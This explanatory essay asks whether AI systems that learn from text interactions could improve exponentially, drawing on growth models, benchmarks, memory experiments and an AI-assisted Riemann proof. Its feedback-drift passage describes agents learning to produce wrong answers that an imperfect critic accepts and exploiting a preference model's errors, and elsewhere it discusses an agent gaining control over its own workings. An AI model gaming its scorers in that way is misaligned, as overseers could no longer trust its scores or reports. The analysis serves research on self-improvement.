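# Can an AI system that learns from text interactions improve exponentially?

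## What the claim means and how improvement is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, with each piece depending on the text before it. Chatbots run on these models, and so do AI agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks in many steps. A company normally trains a model, releases it, and replaces it with a better one some months later. Some researchers think such a system could also improve through its own text interactions, such as conversations, text games, sessions at a code terminal, and exchanges with a program that checks proofs. Whatever it learned would make the next thing easier to learn. In the boldest version of the idea, the improvement would be exponential, meaning that ability would multiply by the same factor in each equal period of time.

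The hope that earlier learning will speed up later learning predates today's chatbots. Mitchell (2015) defined a never-ending learning agent as one that gathers many kinds of knowledge over years and uses what it already knows "to improve subsequent learning". *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) applies this idea to a closed language system, which receives nothing from outside and takes its own text outputs as inputs. Schaul argues that such a system could go far beyond its starting data if it had informative feedback, broad enough experience and enough computing power. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that developers at the leading AI companies speak instead of recursive self-improvement, in which models find ways to improve themselves and build their own successors.

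These three ideas are easy to confuse. Mitchell's definition is about compounding, where each gain speeds up later gains. Schaul's argument is about how far improvement could go and does not establish how fast it would happen. The companies are describing a series of different models, and many engineers and a growing supply of chips also contribute to their development. Any of the three could be true without exponential growth.

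### What a model keeps and what it loses

A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit of the network influences the others. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and each error is used to adjust the weights slightly. In the shorter stages that follow, fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific set of data, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high score. The weights normally stay fixed after release. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, points out that telling a chatbot it did well does not change them.

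The context does change during use. It is the text that the model can read while it produces an answer, including instructions, the conversation so far, documents and the output of tools. Contexts have become very long. One of Google's older models could take in about two million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), or some 25 novels. But the context disappears at the end of a session unless the harness saves it. The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, stores its notes and decides which of them enter the context next time. When a chatbot seems to remember a user from last week, the harness has added a stored note to the context.

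Most experiments that bear on the claim take place in written environments, where everything the system perceives and does is text. In a text game, the program prints a description of a room, the player types a command, and the program prints what happened. At a code terminal, the agent types commands and gets back results and error messages. In a chat, the other party is usually a person. These environments differ a good deal in what a model can learn from them. A text game provides a score. A terminal can run a test suite, which is one kind of verifier, meaning anything that checks whether an output is right. A proof checker or another model can also serve as a verifier. A chat usually ends with no score. Schaul's "language games" are written environments with a set of rules for exchanging text and a score for each player at the end.

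### Two ways of learning from experience

A single formula covers the different ways in which a system can learn from such experience. It comes from *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of linked professional tasks on which even the best system passed fewer than half of the levels:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights and s for whatever the system stores outside them, such as notes, saved skills or records of past cases. The experience e includes the system's actions, the responses to them, and any score or comment. The update procedure U takes θ, s and e and returns new weights, a new stored state, or both.

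Learning in deployment changes only s or the current context, while θ stays fixed. An agent learns in this sense when it fails to install a program, works out why, and writes the reason into a file for next time. Learning through training changes θ. It includes self-training, in which developers train a model on its own outputs, usually after filtering out the bad ones. Training can alter the model's behaviour everywhere, so there is a risk that new material will overwrite old abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

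Some people don't count the first kind, storing text, as learning. According to Transformer, learning is fundamentally a change in weights, and a model with a notebook is like a man with no memory who keeps checking his notes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* makes a similar comparison to a line of students who have never touched a saxophone, each of whom plays one session and leaves written notes for the next. The last student probably wouldn't play well. The analogy is stronger for skills that are hard to put into words than for work in a code terminal, where notes can fully capture much of what an agent needs to know, such as which command fails or where a file is. Experiments are needed to find out how much stored text can do, and the formula applies to both kinds of learning.

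The subscript n on U indicates that the way the agent learns can also change. An agent that fills a notebook with facts about a company's software changes s but not U. If it rewrites its procedure for taking notes or checking its work, it changes U, because the next update will run differently. *Continual Learning Exam* reserves the term recursive self-improvement for retained changes that improve how later improvements come about. Gains from accumulating facts might still compound, if known facts make new ones easier to find, but a rising score alone is not enough to distinguish accumulation from recursive self-improvement.

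### Three time scales

Improvement also looks different depending on the timescale. The shortest timescale is a single run, in which an agent works on one task for minutes, hours or days and its best result so far improves.

Improvement can also be measured on a longer scale, over repeated rounds of one system. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), the rounds are episodes of an unfamiliar game, which agents replay with or without lessons from earlier episodes. In self-training, each round consists of producing answers and training on them. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) reported self-training gains that were in some cases exponential from round to round. The gains in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) were more ordinary. Its model learned to write chains of commands for Bash, a language for controlling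 a computer by text. Between the first and third rounds of training, accuracy rose by 21.4 percentage points on chains of six commands and by at most 4.1 points on chains shorter than five. Part of the early gain came from learning to write the right number of commands, which took one round. Before training, the model had answered about 70% of multi-step instructions with a single command. Rounds can also differ in time and cost, so if each takes twice as much computing as the last, a steady gain per round is a shrinking gain per dollar.

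The longest scale is calendar time, across successive models. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which an agent succeeds at a given rate, usually 50%. The research group METR found that this length doubled about every seven months on software tasks. But nearly everything changes from one model to the next, including the data, the chips and the training methods. AI now also contributes to the improvement by helping to develop new models. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, under human supervision, according to Huamani and Ortutay. Even smooth exponential growth on this scale would therefore not show that learning from text interactions had caused it.

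Whether improvement looks exponential can depend on whether it is measured within a single run or across successive models. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, followed agents through runs of at least twelve hours on 134 tasks, excluding those whose main difficulty was visual. Within a run, average performance rose and then flattened. Across models released from September 2025 onwards, the amount that the best agents gained in their first two hours doubled roughly every three months.

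### Shapes of growth

In ordinary speech, "exponential" often just means "fast". The table shows five kinds of growth, using invented numbers that all start from 10.

| Kind of growth | Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | add 10 each step | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Power law | 10 times the square root of the step number | 10 | 14 | 17 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
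| Exponential | double each step | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| Faster than exponential | multiply by 2, then 3, then 4, and so on | 10 | 20 | 60 | 240 | 1,200 | 7,200 |
| S-shaped, ceiling 100 | triple the odds (value ÷ distance to ceiling) | 10 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 90 | 96 |

In a power law, the output changes as a fixed power of the input, so each doubling of the output requires multiplying the input by the same factor. The power law in the table reaches 20 at step 4 and 40 only at step 16. Other power laws rise more steeply, but all of them eventually fall behind any exponential. Improvement that compounds can also follow a power law. If the speed of improvement is proportional to the square root of the level already reached, the level grows with the square of time, which is fast but not exponential.

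The S-shaped row deserves a second look, because for the first three steps it is ahead of the exponential one. Its growth factor falls from the start (2.5, then 2, then 1.5), but someone with three slightly noisy measurements would have trouble seeing that. *EdgeBench* fits its runs with a relative of this curve, the log-sigmoid, which is S-shaped when the time axis is logarithmic:

S(t) = M / (1 + (h/t)^β)

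S is the score after time t, M the ceiling, h the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and β the steepness. With β equal to 1 and h at nine hours, an agent reaches 10% of its ceiling after one hour, 25% after three, 50% after nine and 75% after 27. These values match the last row of the table, but each step now takes three times as long as the one before. Early on, when t is much smaller than h, the formula reduces to a power law in time, and growth is not exponential at any point on the curve.

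Whether improvement looks exponential also depends on whether it is plotted against time or computing. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that a power law in computing becomes an exponential in time if computing itself grows exponentially. For example, if an ability is proportional to the square root of the computing used, and developers use four times as much each year, the ability doubles every year. The doubling would stop if the amount of computing stayed constant.

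### Why the choice of measure matters

Suppose three successive versions of a system get 90%, 99% and 99.9% of their steps right. Measured by accuracy, the improvement is small and shrinking: nine points, then nine tenths of a point. Measured by errors it is a tenfold fall each time, from one in ten to one in a hundred to one in a thousand. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show what this does to long tasks. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole, then the number of steps H that it can complete with success rate s is

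H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The three versions have a 50% chance of completing tasks of about 7, 69 and 693 steps. Their performance therefore levels off if measured by accuracy, grows exponentially if measured by task length, and grows linearly if measured by the number of nines in the accuracy figure.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the system never corrects itself. Neither assumption holds in practice, and Sinha and colleagues found that many models make more errors once their own earlier mistakes are in the context. Even without these assumptions, accuracy cannot pass 100%, so no percentage score can grow exponentially for long, however the underlying ability changes. The right measure depends on what one wants to know. Fogelson and colleagues imagine one software engineer who checks an agent's code every few hours and cares how often it is right, and another who wants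 to hand over the longest possible job. Progress must eventually run out for the first engineer but may continue indefinitely for the second.

Writers sometimes mistake growth in one measure for growth in general ability. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) begins from the seven-month doubling of the time horizon and concludes that AI systems are becoming "over three times more capable each year". That figure is correct for the length of tasks, but there is no agreed unit for measuring whether general capability has tripled.

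### What a result must show

To support the claim, then, a result needs a stated axis in the first place: what grew, and against hours, rounds, computing or months.

It must also show a growth factor that stays constant or rises over equal steps of that axis, for long enough to rule out the early part of an S-shaped curve. METR fitted an exponential to its time-horizon data, but *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the same data. Among the variants of the paper's own model, the S-shaped one had by far the lowest error, but there were few data points, and the same points were used for fitting and testing. Since both curves can fit the data, we can't tell from the data which one future progress will follow.

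Luck can also look like improvement. A record of the best result so far can only go up, and an agent that learns nothing will still raise it by trying again. With a 10% chance of success per attempt, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. To control for this, researchers can give the same total time to a copy of the system that keeps no memory between attempts. *EdgeBench* did so on 17 tasks, comparing one continuous twelve-hour run with the best of six separate two-hour attempts. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the separate attempts 36.1, so repetition alone achieved most of the score and experience added 6.9 points.

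Last, the gains have to carry over to new tasks, since a system that only gets better at the problem in front of it has to start again with the next one. The cleanest way to check this is to run the same agent through the same series of tasks twice, once keeping its stored state and once resetting it before every task. *Continual Learning Exam* recommends this comparison for isolating the value of retained knowledge, and Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, carried one out with five agents on small machine-learning projects. A quarter of the way through the time allowed, the agents that kept their state led by 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. At the deadline the lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead. On the artificial tasks in the series, four of the five agents had a larger average lead on every later task than on the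 first. This shows only that memory helps, because on the first task neither copy has anything to remember. Compounding would require the lead to keep growing from the second task onward.

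## Theoretical arguments that learning from text could compound

A lead of that kind keeps growing only if a system that has learned more also learns faster. One equation covers most of the possibilities:

dC/dt = kCᵖ

In the equation dC/dt = kC^p, dC/dt is how fast capability C grows over time t. The exponent p sets how strongly that speed depends on current capability. Everything else that affects the speed goes into k, including computing power, the supply of problems, and how long it takes to find out whether an answer was right. If p is 0, a strong system learns no faster than a weak one, and capability grows in a straight line. If p is above 0, growth compounds. If p is below 0, each gain makes the next one slower, as happens when the easy discoveries come first.

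Suppose that C starts at 1 and k stays at 1. For p = 0.5, dividing both sides by the square root of C and integrating gives C = (1 + t/2)², which is a power law. For p = 1, the solution is the exponential C = eᵗ. For p = 1.5, it is C = 1/(1 − t/2)². The denominator reaches zero at t = 2, so capability becomes infinite then.

| Time | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
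| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 1.99 | 2.99 | 3.98 | 7.32 | 40,000 |

The doubling times explain the difference. Each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before with p = 0.5, the same time with p = 1, and about 0.7 times as long with p = 1.5. In the last case, an endless series of doublings fits into two units of time. In practice, chips, electricity or suitable problems would run short before anything became infinite, and k would fall. The three compounding cases are also hard to tell apart from early data, since the table shows them within 14% of one another at time 0.5.

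Disagreements about k can matter as much as disagreements about p. If p is 1 but k falls from 1 to 1/2 after one unit of time, 1/3 after two and 1/4 after three, capability grows linearly. If p is 0, nothing compounds, but capability can still grow exponentially if a company buys exponentially more computing each year and k rises in proportion. The value of p also depends on how capability is measured. If C grows with p = 0.5, its square grows with p = 0.75, so an estimate of p means little without the measure it came from.

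Four arguments suggest that p is above 0. Better agents may gather better experience, they may reuse what they have learned, many copies may pool their lessons, and small gains in reliability may greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can finish.

### Better experience and reusable skills

A learning agent's actions partly determine what it learns from. In a text game, a beginner who dies in the second room learns about only two rooms, while a better player who reaches the tenth learns about more of the game. At a code terminal, an agent that can install a program can also learn from the program's results. Schaul gives self-play as a model case, in which one system plays both sides of a game and each win or loss guides the next round of learning.

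Self-play works because the opponent improves too. Most tasks don't get harder on their own, so an agent's experience on a fixed set of tasks becomes less informative as it improves. A pass-or-fail result carries the most information, one bit, when the chance of passing is 50%. At 99% it carries about 0.08 bits, because the result was nearly certain beforehand. An agent can also narrow its own experience by repeatedly returning to what it already does well. Better experience therefore speeds up learning only while the tasks become harder and more varied as fast as the agent improves.

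The argument that reuse compounds is clearest when skills are built from other skills. If each skill combines ten simpler ones, as a script might combine ten commands, a skill in the third layer carries out 1,000 basic steps in one call, and each new layer multiplies that number by ten. Schaul sees early signs of this kind of loop in Voyager, an agent for the video game Minecraft that saves working programs in a skill library.

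Growth by a factor of ten per layer is exponential in time only if each layer takes no longer to build than the one below. Higher layers may well take longer, because a library of 1,000 skills contains almost half a million pairs, most of them useless, and the agent has to find the useful ones. A flaw in a low-level skill also spreads to every skill built on it.

The agent must notice which steps belong together. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab with the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, said this ability to form abstractions and plan with them is "totally missing" from current systems. He gave the example of elite athletes, who invent odd private terms for very specific things they do, or do them without having a name for them. If he is right, p would stay low however many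 skills a library held, because the agent would only collect skills, and people would still have to supply the concepts.

### Many copies that pool what they learn

Software can copy its experience into other software, which people can't do with each other. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines billions of human-like intelligences on servers that copy and merge everything they learn. Patel relays a suggestion from the researcher Beren Millidge that agents could do different jobs and a central model could then absorb their lessons in batches through distillation, which means training one model to reproduce what others have learned. The agents could be specialists, each with a common core of reasoning ability plus the knowledge its job requires. Patel expects this pooling of knowledge to drive improvement beyond human level more than models writing their successors'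 code will.

Patel also doubted that the methods of the time were close to it. AI companies were paying for special training environments to teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this training would be pointless if the models were about to learn on the job as people do. In one of the essay's examples, a biologist's work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher called this a textbook problem and said a model could easily be trained for it. Patel objected that nobody wants to build a training pipeline for every such task in every laboratory, and that a human assistant doesn't need one.

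Even if pooling works, Patel expects diminishing returns, and suspects they follow a power law in the number of copies. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal and the next thousand less. The millionth would probably encounter little of importance that the other 999,999 had missed.

Such a law can keep p at 0 even when the copies share everything they learn and a better system attracts more work. Suppose the pool's knowledge grows with the square root of the number of jobs its copies have done, and customers hand out new jobs at a rate proportional to that knowledge. Four times as many completed jobs then bring twice the knowledge, which doubles the rate of new jobs. As a result, knowledge grows linearly over time, and p is 0. If knowledge grew with the 0.8 power of the number of jobs, p would be 0.75. Under the square-root rule, exponential growth would require the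 rate of new jobs to rise with the square of the pool's knowledge.

An unnamed commenter on Patel's essay replies that even if AI needs 1,000 times as much data as a person to learn a job, tens of thousands of copies could collect it, and the group could learn the job faster than a person would. The group could also decide for itself which skills it lacked and build training environments for them. The commenter concedes that some things are out of reach, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. The number of copies mostly affects k, because ten thousand copies might multiply the speed of learning by ten thousand, but only once. However, a more capable group could make better decisions about what to learn next, which would raise p.

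Pooling also has a drawback for individual users. Javed objected in the Sequoia Capital interview that someone who wants to teach a model something specific has to compete with everyone else whose data goes into the same update. Patel observed that earlier supposed flywheels, such as the data that companies collect from chatbot users, had done little to reduce competition between those companies. If pooled experience had been compounding strongly, the company with the most users should have gained a growing lead.

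### Longer tasks from fewer errors

Improving reliability seems a promising route to exponential growth, because small gains in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a system can complete. If errors are independent, the chance of getting n steps in a row right is the accuracy per step raised to the power n. Setting that chance to 50% gives Sinha and colleagues' formula for task length, which yields 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. When errors are rare, the length is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length.

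The formula leaves out how long it takes to reduce errors. Suppose an agent learns only from its own mistakes, and each mistake lowers its error rate by the same fraction. At 99% accuracy it makes a mistake about every 100 steps, and at 99.9% about every 1,000. Each tenfold reduction in the error rate therefore takes about ten times as much practice as the last, and the length of task the agent can handle grows linearly with practice. That length would grow exponentially over time only if the amount the agent practised each day grew in proportion to it. This might happen if people gave a more reliable agent more work.

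The assumption that errors are independent also fails for real agents, since many make more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues found that larger models still showed this effect, but models that reasoned at length before answering did not. The effect matters only when an agent can recover from a mistake, because otherwise the first mistake already ruins the task. An agent with 99% accuracy that fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes can go as far as one with 99.9% accuracy, about 693 steps, provided that the mistakes in its context don't lead to more.

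The case for compounding would be stronger if agents got better at repair by doing it. In one respect, longer tasks make this improvement harder, because an agent scored only after 693 steps has to work out which step caused a failure.

### A closed system that learns from its own text

Each of these routes could depend on outside help, such as harder tasks, new customers or a person who notices the mistakes. Schaul considers a closed system, which receives no such help. An agent inside the system changes over time, and an observer outside judges how well it performs. The observer's judgement cannot reach the agent, so the agent must learn from a substitute within the system, such as a reward rule or a critic that grades its answers.

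Schaul defines self-improvement as a process in which an agent's outputs affect what it later learns from, and its performance rises. If the outputs can also serve as inputs, Schaul calls the process recursive self-improvement. This is a looser use of the term than in *Continual Learning Exam*, since the agent's way of learning may stay the same throughout. When inputs and outputs are both language, Schaul calls it "Socratic learning". Schaul asks the reader to imagine what a circle of philosophers would have worked out by now if they had talked undisturbed for millennia, with no new observations of the world.

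Such a system has to meet conditions on feedback, coverage and scale. The feedback must be informative enough to learn from and must keep matching what the observer wants. Reinforcement learning can use correct feedback to improve an agent's behaviour, but it cannot fix feedback that is wrong. Coverage means that the experience the agent generates for itself keeps including everything the observer cares about. Good feedback doesn't guarantee this, because even a critic that always ranks the better of two answers higher can't help if the agent never produces the better one. Scale means having enough computing power and memory.

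Schaul thinks none of the usual training methods for language models meets the feedback condition. Predicting the next piece of text gives a reliable score, but the score doesn't match what people want from the model and can't guide it beyond its training data. Human preferences reflect what people want by definition, but they have to come from outside the system. A model trained to imitate those preferences can be part of the system, but the agent may learn to exploit its mistakes.

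The proposed solution is to play many language games, such as scored debates, negotiations and role-play. Playing a single game, even for millennia, would probably teach the agent only narrow skills. Nobody knows how to write one score that captures everything worth learning, but it is much easier to write a reliable score for one narrow game. The system would then need a "meta-critic" to decide which games to keep. It could decide after seeing what a game had taught the agent, and wouldn't have to judge every sentence the agent wrote.

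Schaul then gives the agent more and more control. It might choose which game to play, then write new games, first as variations on old ones and later from scratch. Finally, it could change its own internal workings. These steps could raise p, because a more capable agent would design better lessons. But the game of choosing and inventing games has no well-defined score, and Schaul leaves open whether a measure such as the agent's recent learning progress would be a good enough substitute.

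Schaul's paper concludes that, with good feedback and coverage, only resources and time would limit the improvement. It sets aside the condition of scale because computing power may keep growing and simple methods have often worked once researchers applied enough of it. But scale matters most for how fast a system improves. A system could satisfy everything in the paper with p at 0.1 or even below 0, and keep improving forever but very slowly.

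### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Schaul's example was a loop that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. An agent reads and writes mathematical statements and proofs, and Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, serves as the verifier. The system starts with a collection of theorems and conjectures, and the agent earns one point for each new proof of one of them. The system also keeps a collection of lemmas, empty at first, which are smaller results that help to prove larger ones. The agent learns to break theorems into parts and to write lemmas that it can reuse. Eventually the checked results include the Riemann hypothesis, and the observer stops the system.

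Two years later the hypothesis had been proved, and an AI had done much of the work. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) reported that a staff member had told an unreleased research version of Claude to try the problem. This first attempt failed, but Claude made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the function's relevant zeros are where the hypothesis predicts, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2% with a proof that a computer could check. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis.

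On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the full proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. This is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Alpöge's note, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), gives a timeline that begins on 6 October with a result from the AI company OpenAI and ends on 16 November. Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas that worked together in a toy version of the problem, and found the corresponding real setting. By Alpöge's account, Claude then "far outpaced" its human partner and made dozens of startling suggestions. One was to build a chain of theta lifts whose length was the square root of the length of the sum they were studying.

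According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the result seemed to need the expertise of the person guiding the model, unlike other recent AI results. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises the magazine's contrast between this result, which Alpöge and Claude worked on together repeatedly over months, and the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

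Like Schaul's loop, the work used a verifier and a growing body of checked lemmas, and it reached the same goal. But the system was far from closed. A person chose the direction, and the timeline began with another company's result. The code also relies on Mathlib, a shared library that formalizes much of modern mathematics and that the Lean community had spent years building, whereas Schaul's second collection starts empty.

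The loop's agent also becomes better at proving things as it collects points. We can't tell from a finished proof whether Claude improved in this way. If its weights stayed the same throughout, the growth was in the code and notes available to it, which is learning in deployment. The August and November results also don't form a growth curve, because the first is a percentage of zeros and the second is a complete proof by other means. If Alpöge's description is right, Claude did much more than look up and combine known results, which weakens Javed's claim that current systems can't form abstractions, at least for mathematics.

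### Whether a closed system can learn anything new

One objection to compounding is that a model that trains on its own text can only rearrange the information it already had. This objection is based on a principle from information theory, that processing data cannot increase the information the data contain about something else. For example, a system that receives nothing from outside cannot find out whether it rained in Lisbon this morning.

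The usual reply is that having information differs from having worked out what follows from it. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but nobody can find those moves just by reading the rules. The axioms of mathematics already implied the Riemann hypothesis in 1859, but deriving it took 167 years and a great deal of computing. A closed system can use computing power to derive such consequences, and as far as its abilities are concerned, each one it finds is new.

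This reply is right about mathematics, games and much of programming, but searching for solutions takes computing power. Suppose a search for proofs has ten plausible moves at every step. Ten times as much computing then extends the search by only one step. If training improves the agent's judgement until only 1.1 moves per step are worth trying on average, the same tenfold increase adds about 24 steps. Better judgement can therefore greatly speed up discovery, which favours a high p. But the remaining problems may also get harder as the system solves the easy ones, which would lower p, and logic alone can't settle which effect is larger.

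### When the feedback drifts

When an agent learns from answers that an imperfect critic accepts, more of those answers will be wrong as the problems get harder. Suppose the critic accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. On easy problems, where the agent is right half the time, just under 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. On problems at the edge of its ability, where it is right 1% of the time, 83% of the accepted answers are wrong. The agent is then learning mostly from mistakes, even though the critic's error rates haven't changed. It may also learn to produce the kinds of wrong answers that the critic accepts.

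Schaul replies that with many games, no single score has to be perfect, and that bad behaviour may be easier to notice once it appears than to prevent through the design of the games. For a real system, Schaul would give up the closed setting so that people could keep checking and adjusting the process. These replies reduce the problem, but the meta-critic's standard for picking games can also be flawed, and the system could then drift for a long time while its scores in every game went up.

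Mathematics has about the best verifiers available, but using them still takes care. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers spent a day checking the code that Alpöge released. They put the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file and used two independent tools to make sure that the code proved exactly that statement. Then they ran several proof checkers, some of which have themselves been proved unable to accept a false result. They worked on an inert copy in case the original contained code that could interfere with the checks. These checks gave much stronger feedback than a chat or an ordinary test suite can, and they allowed the communities to certify the proof before mathematicians understood it. One expert told Quanta Magazine that the formal proof was the only reason to take the informal explanation seriously.

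A result can pass a perfect verifier without being worth having. In Schaul's loop, the agent earns points only for proving statements in a given collection. If it could add its own statements, it could earn points forever by proving that 2 + 2 = 4, 2 + 3 = 5 and so on. The number of proofs would rise, perhaps exponentially, without giving the observer anything useful.

### A world too large to simulate

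Sutton and Javed argue that no system could learn enough from a model of the world that people build for it. Their big world hypothesis is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge can only be a rough approximation, so the agent has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton called synthetic data (training data that programs or models generate) a "big mistake" because a small program can only generate a small world. He could not have learned from a simulation, for example, what the interviewers were thinking.

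Javed's version of the argument is that human experts currently have to decide which synthetic data is good. In his example, no amount of synthetic data will help build a drone that finds its way by echoes, as a bat does, until people have worked out how it should fly. One of the interviewers replied that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and do well. Javed answered that large teams of engineers had to build those simulators, find where they differed from real roads, and correct them repeatedly. Both founders accept simulators that an agent learns from its own experience and can correct on its own.

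Sutton makes an exception for mathematics and games, where the agent already knows how each move changes the situation, so the Riemann proof is not a counterexample. His objection also isn't really to text, since he said that a machine that learns from experience could operate entirely on the internet, for example by directing network traffic or acting as an assistant on someone's phone. A user's reply or an error message from a real server contains information that no closed system could have produced. Sutton's objection is therefore a strong argument against Schaul's philosophers but a much weaker one against an agent that works with people through text all day.

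Human labor is also becoming less of a bottleneck. Javed asked who would produce the synthetic data if all the engineers at the AI companies went on holiday. That question has less force than it would have had a year earlier, because Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's model research under human supervision.

If the world is endless, as in the big world hypothesis, an agent never runs out of things to learn, and its capability has no natural ceiling. But much of what it learns will be local. For example, knowing how one customer likes reports written doesn't make it faster to learn the next customer's tastes. Such an agent could improve for as long as it ran, with p in the growth equation close to 0.

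How far this limits compounding depends on how much carries over from one domain to another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything with a definite test, including making AI better at making AI. Williams thinks it equally possible that the skill hardly extends beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that models which solve the hardest problems in mathematics will still struggle to plan a wedding. AI research falls between these two kinds of task. Developers can test a new training method by measuring whether the resulting model scores higher, but the test may take weeks of computing and the scores may miss what people care about. If gains in mathematics and code speed up that research, they would raise k for every other kind of learning, even in domains where an agent's own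 experience barely compounds.

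## Experiments with fixed models that keep notes and memories

Learning in deployment works as a loop. The agent attempts a task, gets feedback, and writes down a lesson or saves a piece of working code. When a similar task comes up, the agent or the harness copies the relevant entry into the context, and the model acts differently although its weights are the same. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) traces the method to two systems from 2023: Voyager, the Minecraft agent with the skill library, and Reflexion, whose agent improved at a task by criticising its own attempts in writing.

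If this kind of learning compounds, an agent with 1,000 notes should gain more from its next task than it did when it had ten.

### The same tasks again

Tablan and colleagues tested the method on customer service for a bank. Their 97 tasks come from the benchmark τ-bench, in which a second language model plays the customer. A task counts as solved only if the bank's database ends up in the correct state. The agent has to search about 700 documents for the bank's rules. Each version of the agent went through all 97 tasks four times. The first version kept no memory between conversations. The second was told after each conversation whether it had succeeded, and the third was also given the correct sequence of actions whenever it had failed. The second and third versions then wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that", which they could look up in later conversations.

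With corrections, the open-weights model Mistral Large solved 9 tasks in the first round, then 18, 16 and 23 in the next three. With only the verdicts, it rose from 5 to 14. Without memory, it averaged about 6 per round and didn't improve. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, rose from 26 tasks to 48 with corrections and averaged 24 without memory. The notes worked, but the gain per round did not grow. For Mistral with corrections, the gains were 9, −2 and 7 tasks.

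One objection is that the agent was just storing the answers to questions it would see again. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, so the agent has to recognise that a rule applies. This is fair, but it covers only repeats of the same 97 tasks. Late in the first round, the store already held lessons from most of the other tasks, and the agents still did about as well as they would have with no memory. For improvement to compound, lessons from some tasks have to help with others, and here they barely did. Tablan and colleagues suspect the benchmark is responsible, because each task depends on its own rule.

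Each model also benefited from the other's notes. When Mistral read the store that Claude had built, its success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9%, above the 23.7% it reached in the fourth round with its own notes. Claude's rate rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with notes from Mistral, the weaker model. This supports the idea that many copies could pool what they learn, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the second model faced the same tasks on which the first had received corrections. The researchers also ran each condition only once, and all three work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested.

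Repeated attempts at a single problem show more precisely how the gains fade. Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, gave eight models up to 20 attempts at each problem in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, keeping every earlier attempt and any feedback on it in the context. In each model's best round, scores across six benchmarks averaged 67% with no feedback, 71% when the model criticised its own answers, and 79% when it was told whether an answer was right or how its code had done on tests. Some of that last gain has little to do with learning, because a model can find the right answer by elimination. The models reached 99.5% on a multiple-choice science test, where a model that has been told its first three answers are wrong has only one left to try.

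Tu and colleagues then let three of the models continue to 50 attempts on two sets of mathematics problems. On the first set, the first 20 attempts added 16.7 percentage points and the next 30 added 2.2. On the second set, they added 21.2 and 3.5 points. The gain per attempt fell by about 90% on both sets.

They also tried methods that carry lessons over from other problems, and these scored between 62% and 64%, below even the version with no feedback. The comparison is somewhat unfair to those methods. For example, the repeated attempts used almost ten times as many tokens on one of the mathematics benchmarks.

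One finding does favour compounding. Models that started out stronger tended to close more of the gap between their first score and a perfect one, with an average correlation of 0.5 across benchmarks. If ability helps a model use feedback, p could be above 0. But the correlation comes from comparing different models, and the same models improved more and more slowly as they gained experience.

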